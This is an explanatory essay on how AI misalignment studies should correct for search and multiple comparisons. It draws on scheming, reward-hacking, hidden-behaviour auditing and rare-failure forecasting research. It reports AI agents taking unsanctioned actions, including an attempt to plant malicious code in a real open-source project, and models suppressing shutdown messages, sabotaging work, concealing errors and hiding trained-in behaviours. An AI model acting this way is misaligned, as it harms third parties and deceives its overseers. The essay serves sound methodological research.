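Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The combination was striking, but it came from a long search, and her trainers did not work out how often one so apt would occur by chance among everything she signed.

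The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim. When he analysed the videos, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research often relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as though they had human intentions. They don't apply every criticism to every paper or claim that scheming is impossible.

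Their criticism of the missing controls is the most relevant to searching. Many studies in effect test whether a model behaves perfectly, but a model can fail that test through ordinary mistakes. In one study of chess-playing agents, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is hard to explain as a mistake. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, and a model may make those simply because it plays badly.

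They also suggest testing whether the menacing story matters. If a model wavers between finishing its work and obeying an instruction to shut down, researchers could give it equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the result shows how the model handles conflicting instructions, not that it is trying to preserve itself.

### The defence of demonstrations as red-teaming

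Researchers who build these demonstrations accept much of this criticism, but argue that the standard of evidence should depend on the purpose. They agree that measuring a model's propensity requires controls, because a prompt can instruct a model to show almost any propensity. In red-teaming, however, they attack a model to test the claim that it always follows its developer's rules, so perfect behaviour is a reasonable null hypothesis and a single violation disproves it. They add that they had openly described their scenarios as contrived.

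Summerfield and colleagues respond to a similar argument with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One call cannot show whether the player is cheating or made a mistake. Both sides are right, because the tennis example is about why the player made the call and whether it will happen again, while the red-teaming defence is about whether a violation is possible. The defence does not apply when someone later cites a red-teaming result as evidence of what a model is inclined to do.

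Another possible reply is that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because it could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues object that this would bias the assessment and damage the field's credibility. A developer can take precautions against an uncertain danger without overstating the evidence for it.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also want the evidence to match the claim. When they re-scored the same set of model responses with different AI judges and slightly different thresholds, the reported misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

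They also measured something like a background rate for "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on narrow harmful data makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They trained a model on a harmless but odd dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. Researchers who find 6% after training on harmful data therefore can't simply attribute that rate to the harm in the data.

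### How a search can create a false cause

Researchers often look for the cause of a behaviour by removing a detail from the scenario and rerunning it. If they tuned the scenario to produce the behaviour, this can become circular analysis, because they use the same set-up to find the behaviour and to explain it.

In an invented example, a researcher writes 40 variants of a scenario in which a company plans to replace an AI model. The model sabotages its work in 2% of runs, whatever the variant and whether or not the company threatens to replace it. The researcher runs each variant 50 times. The probability that a given variant shows sabotage at least four times, a rate of 8% or more, is

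$$p = 1-\sum_{j=0}^{3}\binom{50}{j}\,0.02^{\,j}\;0.98^{\,50-j} \approx 0.0178.$$

The probability that at least one of the 40 does is $1-(1-p)^{40}$, or about 51%. On average, the best variant shows a rate of 7.2%, more than three times the true rate.

Suppose the best variant shows sabotage in 8% of runs. The researcher removes the threat of replacement, runs the scenario another 50 times, and on average sees 2%. The threat had no effect, but the drop makes it look as though it caused most of the sabotage. The drop is an example of regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly luck, so the next result tends to be closer to the average.

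A drop from four cases to one is not statistically significant. But if the researcher repeats the procedure with ten different scenarios and pools the results, the totals will be around 36 cases in 500 runs with the threat and 10 in 500 without it. Selection alone produces this difference of almost 4σ.

Rerunning the chosen variant with the threat still in place would expose the error, because the variant's rate would also fall to about 2%. Splitting the data in a physics search works for the same reason.

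Fresh runs do not correct for a lucky choice of wording. Suppose the true rate varies unpredictably from one combination of details to another, mostly near 2% but occasionally as high as 10%, and threats raise it as often as they lower it. If the researcher tunes the wording with the threat in place, they will tend to find one of the 10% combinations. Removing the threat creates a combination that nobody has tuned, so its rate will probably be closer to 2%. New runs will confirm the drop, and the threat did matter in that wording. But removing an irrelevant detail might have had the same effect, so the drop doesn't show that the model generally tries to preserve itself.

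### A study designed to avoid circular analysis

When Järviniemi and colleagues built the scenarios for their 2026 propensity study, the first versions typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they revised them until such behaviour appeared. Some scenarios needed only a couple of changes, while others needed about a dozen attempts or substantial rewriting.

They tested each revision on random combinations of the details they planned to study, and aimed for changes that raised the average rate across all of them. They also tested revisions on randomly chosen models to avoid tuning the scenarios to one model's weaknesses. Both precautions address the problem of lucky wording, which fresh runs alone would not solve.

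They also preregistered their research questions and analysis, publishing the plan in advance. They later departed from it by dropping three models that were too expensive to run and changing two details of the statistical analysis, which they say made little difference.

#### Twelve factors in 11 environments

The researchers varied 12 factors independently. They called six of them strategic, because a model pursuing a goal would have reason to respond to them:

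- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people want
- whether someone threatens to replace or restrict the model
- whether people will review its actions
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything
- whether its written reasoning is private

The other six were instructions against misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag that marks the model's reasoning.

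The researchers built these factors into 11 environments, with a few exceptions where a factor did not fit. In one environment, a model chooses which messages a chief executive should see and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. The researchers ran 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and collected 628,653 samples. An AI judge checked each sample for a specific behaviour.

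For each model, they then estimated how much each factor changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. If $P$ is its probability, their equation is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}),$$

where $b$ sets the baseline and $c_i(F_i)$ is the effect of factor $i$ at its current setting. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%.

The judge flagged 21% of all samples, but this is a poor estimate of how often models misbehave, because the researchers had tuned the environments and sampled some models and environments more than others. GPT-5's results depended heavily on the environment. The judge flagged none of its 5,309 samples in ten of the environments, but 678 of 2,248 (30%) in the remaining one, where it had to report an incorrect automated decision in a summary. A researcher who had tested only that environment could have concluded that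 GPT-5 often conceals errors. Järviniemi and colleagues say that some of the flagged cases there may come from models misunderstanding the task.

#### What influenced the models

The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about independence. When a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect on a particular model in a particular environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. This consistency is good evidence that the effects are not due to one particular wording.

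Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of the variation that the 12 factors could explain. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30% and 70%. This share did not clearly rise or fall as models became more capable.

More capable models responded more strongly to goal conflicts. The effect was especially large for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, but much of it came from one environment, where a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase. When there was a goal conflict, these models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. The researchers think this may have been harmless caution.

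The models behaved much the same whether or not misbehaving could achieve anything. The researchers treat this as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the models. But the threats and conflicts could run to several paragraphs, while the clues about whether an action would work were often subtler, so the models may have missed those clues.

#### Remaining weaknesses

Despite the precautions, some circular analysis remained. The random combinations favoured conditions that the researchers expected to increase misbehaviour, and 75% of them included a goal conflict. Revisions were therefore more likely to suit scenarios with a conflict, which could exaggerate the effect of conflict. The bias is probably not large, because 85% of the combinations let misbehaviour achieve its aim, and that factor still had little effect.

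The researchers optimised every environment to produce unsanctioned behaviour, and some models, especially the Claude 4.5 family, wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The study therefore supports conclusions about what influences models in scenarios like these, but not about how often they misbehave in ordinary use.

### Why researchers should still search hard

Deployment is also a very large number of trials. If a model does something dangerous once in a million uses, 10,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of revealing it, but ten million uses should produce about ten cases. If none of the 10,000 tests fails, we can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A rate just below that would mean almost 3,000 failures in ten million uses.

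More trials raise the chance of a false alarm in a physics search, but the chance of a real failure in deployment. Random testing would rarely find such failures in time, which is a strong reason to search for them deliberately.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a deliberate search can find cases too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others by looking at the wrong kind of input. They propose a way to estimate from a much smaller test how bad the worst cases in deployment will be.

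#### Forecasting from near misses

Their method uses the "elicitation probability" of each query, the chance that a model shows the behaviour when it receives that query. A query can have a small but measurable probability even if the model behaves well on nearly every attempt. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. If these points lie close to a straight line, extending it gives a forecast for rarer queries.

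For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The value of $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase in rarity reduces the remaining value by a third. The forecast is therefore a probability of at least about 4.6% for one query in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000.

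Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

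They also forecast misaligned choices. They generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In tests where no prompt had yet made the misaligned answer the more likely one, they forecast what share of prompts would do so. On average, these forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. But answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what a model does in an open-ended task.

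#### A later test with real user prompts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

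The method works only if the highest scores stay on the same line beyond the test set and the test set includes the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures. If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment, the forecast will be too low. Jones and colleagues generated their queries about each substance from a single instruction, so they were probably more alike than real prompts are. This similarity may explain why the forecasts were more often too high than too low.

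Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. In two simplified settings, such training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

Other researchers estimate how often rare behaviour occurs by correcting for the way they searched for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, in which researchers steer a model towards harmful answers and then adjust the results for how much the steering changed the odds. This gives a rate for a particular query, but researchers still need to know which queries users will send. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a different estimation method. According to that paper, such rates could also make the forecasts of Jones and colleagues more precise.

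### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. The Institute says in its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

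The transcripts show that agents can take unsanctioned action, and the total number of runs makes it possible to estimate how often. They did so in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. But 8% is an average over seven models, not the rate for Mythos 5. If each model had about 17 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about half of its own.

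This was a routine test of cyber capabilities, so the Institute had not tuned the challenge to produce misaligned behaviour, which researchers do in many propensity studies. Selection could still affect the 8% figure, because the challenge drew attention after something went wrong. A rate for cyber evaluations in general would also have to include the evaluations in which nothing went wrong.

The rate in ordinary use could be very different. The agents had internet access, and the Institute had switched off filters designed to prevent cyber misuse. Neither model was commercially available in the form tested, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

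## How can misalignment studies account for how much they searched?

AI researchers can borrow most of the physicists' remedies. Some need only arithmetic, while others need extra training runs, a model known to be free of the suspected behaviour, or a record of everything the researchers tried.

### A stricter threshold

The Bonferroni correction works for an AI study as it does in physics, if the list of tests is complete. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) used it to study methods that train a language model to respond consistently, for example when the same question is asked in a different form. These methods are cheap because they need few human-written answers, but they could entrench a fault that the model shows consistently.

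The researchers trained open models to have one of four faults: sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task), emergent misalignment, or reliance on misleading patterns in the training data. They then applied seven consistency methods to each fault, which made 28 combinations. For each combination, they counted how many of 20 to 27 training runs made the fault rarer. If the method had no effect, about half of the runs should make it rarer.

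With 28 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/28, or 0.00179. Six combinations passed:

| Fault | Method | Runs that made the fault rarer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Activation consistency | 20 of 20 | 0.000002 |
| Reward hacking | Bias-augmented consistency | 19 of 20 | 0.00004 |
| Emergent misalignment | Activation consistency | 19 of 20 | 0.00004 |
| Emergent misalignment | Bias-augmented consistency | 19 of 20 | 0.00004 |
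| Sycophancy | Self-confidence | 4 of 27 | 0.0003 |
| Sycophancy | Activation consistency | 2 of 20 | 0.0004 |

The activation and bias-augmented methods train a model to treat a prompt with a misleading cue as it would the same prompt without the cue. The self-confidence method samples three answers and trains the model on the one it rates most probable. In the last two rows, training usually made sycophancy worse.

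Another seven combinations had p-values below 0.05 but did not meet the corrected threshold. If none of the methods had an effect, chance would put only about 1.4 of the 28 tests below 0.05, so most of the seven are probably real effects. Six of them would have been significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

Africa and Mani also pooled the methods and ran one test per fault. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually became rarer, but sycophancy did so in only 43 of 174 runs. All three results easily remain significant after correction for four tests. Pooling gives a stronger test, but it can't show which method is responsible.

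These p-values are valid only if the runs are independent, and they may not be fully independent. In one check on emergent misalignment, the researchers compared 75 retrained models with only 20 starting models. If a starting model scored badly by chance, every run compared with it would tend to look like an improvement.

### Counting training runs instead of samples

A researcher can sample a trained model thousands of times, but all the samples come from one training run. Repeating the training with a different random seed may produce a model that behaves differently. More samples measure the first model more precisely but don't show how much behavior varies between training runs.

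Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, accounted for how much they searched by comparing whole training runs. Models that learn to hack rewards during training can become misaligned in other ways, but telling them during training that hacking is acceptable can prevent this. The researchers asked whether they could get the same protection by first training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws.

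After learning to hack, four models trained on the documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and five models trained without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five, and only the real division puts the four highest scores in the group of four. If the documents made no difference, every division would be equally likely, so an exact permutation test gives a p-value of 1/126, or about 0.008.

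With so few runs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/126, which is the value obtained. It remains significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction for at most six comparisons, because six times 1/126 is 0.048 and seven times is 0.056. Sampling more prompts from each model would not change this limit.

For two groups of $n$ runs each, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}.$$

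The 2 is there because swapping the groups gives an equally extreme division.

| Runs in each group | Smallest p-value | Most comparisons at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | None |
| 4 | 0.029 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0079 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.0022 | 23 |
| 7 | 0.00058 | 85 |

A study that made 28 comparisons this way would therefore need at least seven runs per group to have any chance of a significant result.

The permutation test also does not account for choices the researchers made before calculating the scores. Jose and Stastny used 8 of the 38 scoring dimensions in Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, partly because those eight distinguished between models. If they judged this on the runs they later compared, the choice would make a difference between the groups more likely to appear. To account for it, they would have to repeat the selection for each of the 126 divisions.

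The selection probably doesn't explain the result, because the models trained on the documents also scored worse on both tests that did not come from Petri. One of those tests had shown some misalignment before the models learned to hack. Without that test, the p-value rises to 0.016.

### Searching a model that should be clean

A strict threshold does not help if the null hypothesis poorly describes what happens without the effect. Africa and Mani assumed that an ineffective method would make a fault rarer in half the runs. But when they retrained models on the models' own answers without selecting for consistency, as a control, reward hacking became rarer in 70% of runs, emergent misalignment in 80%, and sycophancy in 30%.

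Some of the apparent effect of consistency training therefore comes from retraining alone. The self-confidence method's effect on sycophancy had a p-value of 0.0003 against the 50% assumption, but 0.062 when compared directly with the control. The bias-augmented method still reduced reward hacking far more than the control did, with a p-value below 0.001.

A researcher who has searched through many prompts can use a control model in a similar way, as physicists use pseudo-experiments:

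1. Choose a control model that resembles the suspect model but lacks the suspected trait. If the trait may come from a particular training dataset, the control could be the same base model trained on harmless data.
2. Fix the search procedure, including the starting prompts, the number of attempts, the rules for changing a prompt, the judge and the score for the strongest finding.
3. Search the suspect model and record its highest score.
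4. Repeat the whole search on the control 99 times, recording the highest score each time.
5. Count the control searches that scored at least as high as the real one. If there are $b$ of them, the p-value is $(b+1)/100$.

The formula adds 1 because, if the two models behave alike, the real search is one of 100 interchangeable searches. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.01, which occurs when no control search matches the real one. Correcting for 28 comparisons would require at least 559 control searches for each comparison.

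As with pseudo-experiments, the researcher does not need to count the places searched. However, 99 searches of one control model only measure how much the searches vary. To show that a training method caused the difference, they would also need several independently trained models of each kind.

#### What AuditBench measures

Null searches are practical when an AI agent does the searching. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit to it. An investigator agent questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeds if an AI judge decides that any guess is right.

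The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58% with the best of 12 additional tools. Every model had a hidden behaviour to find, so these rates measure power. The benchmark does not report how often the agent would make a convincing accusation against a model with no hidden behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, or about 11,600 in all, so 99 more on a model with no hidden behaviour would have increased the total by less than 1%.

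Misalignment studies can produce false alarms. One tool alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often produced false confessions of misalignment. The agent followed these leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

Researchers could roughly estimate the false alarm rate from the existing results by comparing the guesses about each model with the 13 behaviours it was not trained to have, and counting how often one matches. A few of those matches would be correct, because some of the behaviours overlap and the base model may have quirks of its own. Searches of the untrained base model would still be useful, although its quirks would complicate those too.

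### Confirming the finding on new material

Researchers can also use the first search to choose a hypothesis and then test it separately, as physicists do when they follow a broad screening with a targeted search. They need to fix the prompts, models, judge, threshold and number of runs before the second test. To get unused prompts, they can write a large set and hold back a random half before running any. Testing new models shows whether the finding is limited to one system, and a second judge may catch errors that the first would repeat.

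Two case studies in AuditBench show why this separation matters. In the first, a model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat access alone and in 8 of 16 with a tool that looks for interpretable features in the model's internal activity. However, the researchers had used this model and 11 others to develop and tune the tools.

The gap between 1 and 8 successes has a one-sided p-value of 0.008. But such a gap could have appeared in any of 672 combinations of 12 tools and 56 models, and chance could produce up to about five of them. The result is therefore weak evidence that this tool helped. The behaviour itself was clearly detectable, since other tools found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

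In the second case, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely noticed this with chat access alone, but did so in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with a tool that makes the model write the user's messages. The researchers had not used this behaviour to develop their tools. Even if the agent had succeeded three times without the tool, the p-value for 15 successes would be about 0.00002, or 1.3% after multiplying by 672.

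Sheshadri and colleagues also confirmed one unplanned finding. An AI rater scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviours other than the planted ones and flagged several. When the researchers sampled the models again about 17,000 times, only one recurred reliably, which was that some models finished their answer and then also wrote the user's reply.

This happened in 20% of the transcripts, and 2,235 of the 2,240 cases came from models that had received one type of training. The researchers found a bug in the data for that training, corrected it and retrained the models. On 20 test prompts, the rate in the worst affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were mistakes by the classifier. Some drop was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked this model and half of the prompts for showing the problem, but selection can't plausibly account for a drop this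 large.

The other flagged behaviours appeared in fewer than 1% of the new samples, and the researchers thought they might be rare sampling accidents. This low rate is enough to reject the idea that they are common side effects, but they could still be rare ones.

### Publishing the search log

Readers can check these corrections only if they know what the researchers tried. Suppose a paper reports that a model sabotaged its work in 3 of 20 runs, and that judge errors and honest mistakes produce a false hit in 1% of runs. For one scenario fixed in advance, three or more false hits would occur in about 1 in 1,000 experiments. If the researchers tried 60 versions and published the one with the most hits, the chance that it would have three or more false hits is about 6%.

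A search log would list every version of every scenario, including abandoned ones, with the model, the number of runs, the number of hits and the reason for the next change. If publishing a prompt would be dangerous, researchers could withhold its text and still report the counts.

Gupta and colleagues include several parts of such a log in a checklist for misalignment studies. Among other things, they ask researchers to:

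- report the size of the dataset and the number of independent trials
- state what counts as a hit, including the exact threshold
- test paraphrases of the prompts, different sampling settings and different random seeds
- give the judge's version, prompt and settings, and compare it with human labels
- report how often the behaviour occurs, and discuss statistical significance when there are only a few cases
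- include harmless examples that resemble the target behaviour, to measure false positives

These items cover the final experiment well, but none requires researchers to report how many scenarios they discarded, whether they fixed the analysis in advance, or how they corrected for multiple comparisons. A study could therefore satisfy every item and still report only the best of 60 scenarios.

Some studies already publish part of this information. Sheshadri and colleagues list the nine strengths they tried for one tool and the 11 and 15 thresholds they tried for two others. They also describe an approach they dropped, steering models towards personas such as a pirate.

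Researchers may have had less freedom than the number of settings suggests. Africa and Mani re-scored their emergent misalignment results at five judge thresholds, but two pairs of thresholds gave identical results, so in effect there were only three. At every threshold, at least 96% of the 75 runs showed less misalignment. This is reassuring, but those runs were more favourable than the full set, in which 72% showed less misalignment.

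### Where the comparison with physics breaks down

The lack of an agreed background model remains the biggest obstacle. Like AI judges, some other detectors make errors that depend on the material. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes, simple classifiers meant to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Both wrongly flagged at least 87% of the examples in which a model was being sarcastic or playing a game that required wrong answers. When a model was just translating a deceptive line, they flagged fewer than 36%. When a model played a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, one probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other flagged 4%.

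The scenarios can contain errors too. In DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for measuring deception, Gupta and colleagues found 27 in which at least one version of the prompt left out a fact the model needed. In one, the model is told to give a tax authority a certificate as proof of a charitable donation, but the prompt doesn't mention that the donation never happened, so handing over the certificate may not be deception. Running the scenario more times would repeat the error.

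For a widely used commercial model, there may be no suitable control either. An older version or a competitor's model differs in many ways and may also have the suspected trait.

#### Searches that adapt

A pseudo-experiment repeats the whole search. A person who searches by reading each transcript and rewriting the prompt can't repeat the process without remembering what they saw before. An AI agent can start each repeat without that memory, so its searches are easier to calibrate.

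AI researchers have one advantage over physicists because they collect new samples when they change a prompt, whereas physicists reuse the same collisions when they change the event selection. If each version of the prompt has its own runs and a known background rate, the Bonferroni correction remains valid even when earlier results influence later prompts. The researcher only has to fix the maximum number of versions in advance and correct for that number.

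Correcting for the number tried so far, and stopping at the first success, does not work. A researcher who does this at the 5% level for up to 50 versions has about a 20% chance of a false alarm. If they don't want to set a maximum, they can test version $n$ at a threshold of

$$\frac{0.05}{n(n+1)}.$$

These thresholds never add up to more than 5%, however long the search lasts, but they quickly become strict. The tenth version would need a p-value below 0.00045.

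#### Related prompts and missing models

Researchers can't know how strongly the results of two prompts are correlated without testing them. If the best of 200 prompts has a local p-value of 0.0005, the global p-value could therefore be anywhere from 0.0005, which is fairly strong evidence, to about 0.1, which is unremarkable. Null searches avoid this problem if the prompts' results are correlated in the same way in the control model.

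Replication may also become impossible, because developers retire or update models, and then nobody outside the company can collect new samples from the original. Saved transcripts help, because other researchers can score them with a different judge, but they can't replace fresh runs. Researchers who study a commercial model therefore have a reason to run the confirmatory test soon after the first finding. Open models don't have this problem, and Sheshadri and colleagues released all of their models.

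### What a stricter threshold costs

A correction that prevents false alarms also makes real hazards easier to miss. In a study like Africa and Mani's, with 20 runs, a fault has to become rarer in at least 15 runs to reach the ordinary threshold of 0.05, and in at least 18 to reach the corrected threshold of 0.00179. If a method truly makes the fault rarer in 80% of runs, the correction lowers the chance of detecting this from 80% to 21%. Doubling the number of runs would raise that chance to 73%.

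Seven results passed the uncorrected threshold but failed the corrected one, and three of them were increases in sycophancy. A developer would be wrong to conclude from the missed threshold that those three training methods are safe, because the pooled results show that consistency training generally makes sycophancy worse.

Precaution is also a reason not to always wait for a strict threshold. Gupta and colleagues note that calls for more evidence have delayed action on tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels. They propose matching the response to the evidence. Showing that a model behaves in a certain way can justify monitoring it, investigating further and telling users about the problem. Evidence that the behaviour causes harm in realistic conditions would strengthen the case for restricting or regulating the model.

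They also accept that exploratory studies are useful for generating hypotheses, as long as researchers label them as exploratory. This seems the best way to handle most early findings about misalignment. A researcher can use a loose threshold to avoid missing a hazard, publish the result as a lead, and test the stronger claim separately.

The second test can be small. To follow up the seven results that narrowly failed, Africa and Mani could do 40 new runs for each, or 280 in total, and correct for only seven comparisons. A result would pass if at least 29 of its 40 new runs went in the expected direction. An effect that appears in 80% of runs would pass 91% of the time.
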